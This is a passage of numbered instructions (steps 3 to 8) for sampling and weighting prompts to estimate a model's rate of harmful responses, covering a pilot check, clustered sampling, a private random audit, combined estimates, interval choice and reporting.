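3. Use the pilot to test the kernel by checking how well it predicts verdicts on prompts left out of the fit. If the pilot contains fewer than about ten harmful verdicts, use an earlier model's results instead. If those are also missing or show no benefit, draw all remaining prompts by simple random sampling.
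4. If the kernel passes, divide the pool into clusters and draw 200 prompts from them in proportion to cluster size. Oversample some clusters only if the aim is a small average error, and keep a substantial share of the tests for prompts that look safe. If the aim is a guaranteed upper limit, keep the allocation proportional.
5. Draw the last 100 prompts by simple random sampling from the whole pool, as an audit. Do this after the model's training ends, and keep the list private. The audit gives an exact binomial interval that doesn't depend on the kernel, the clusters or the weights. At a harm rate of 5% its standard error is 2.2 points, so it can expose only large mistakes in the rest of the evaluation.
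6. Combine the three estimates with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, fixed in advance. Each is unbiased, so their weighted average is too. If clustering removes 20% of the variance, the combined variance is 10% lower than that of 400 simple random prompts.
7. Use a normal interval only if there are at least about ten harmful verdicts and they are not concentrated in one oversampled cluster. With fewer, use exact binomial limits.
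8. Report the interval together with the number of harmful verdicts, the pool and its date, the judge, the number of responses per prompt, the clusters and every prompt's chance of selection. State whether the pilot influenced the choice of kernel, and give the audit result separately even if it disagrees with the combined estimate.
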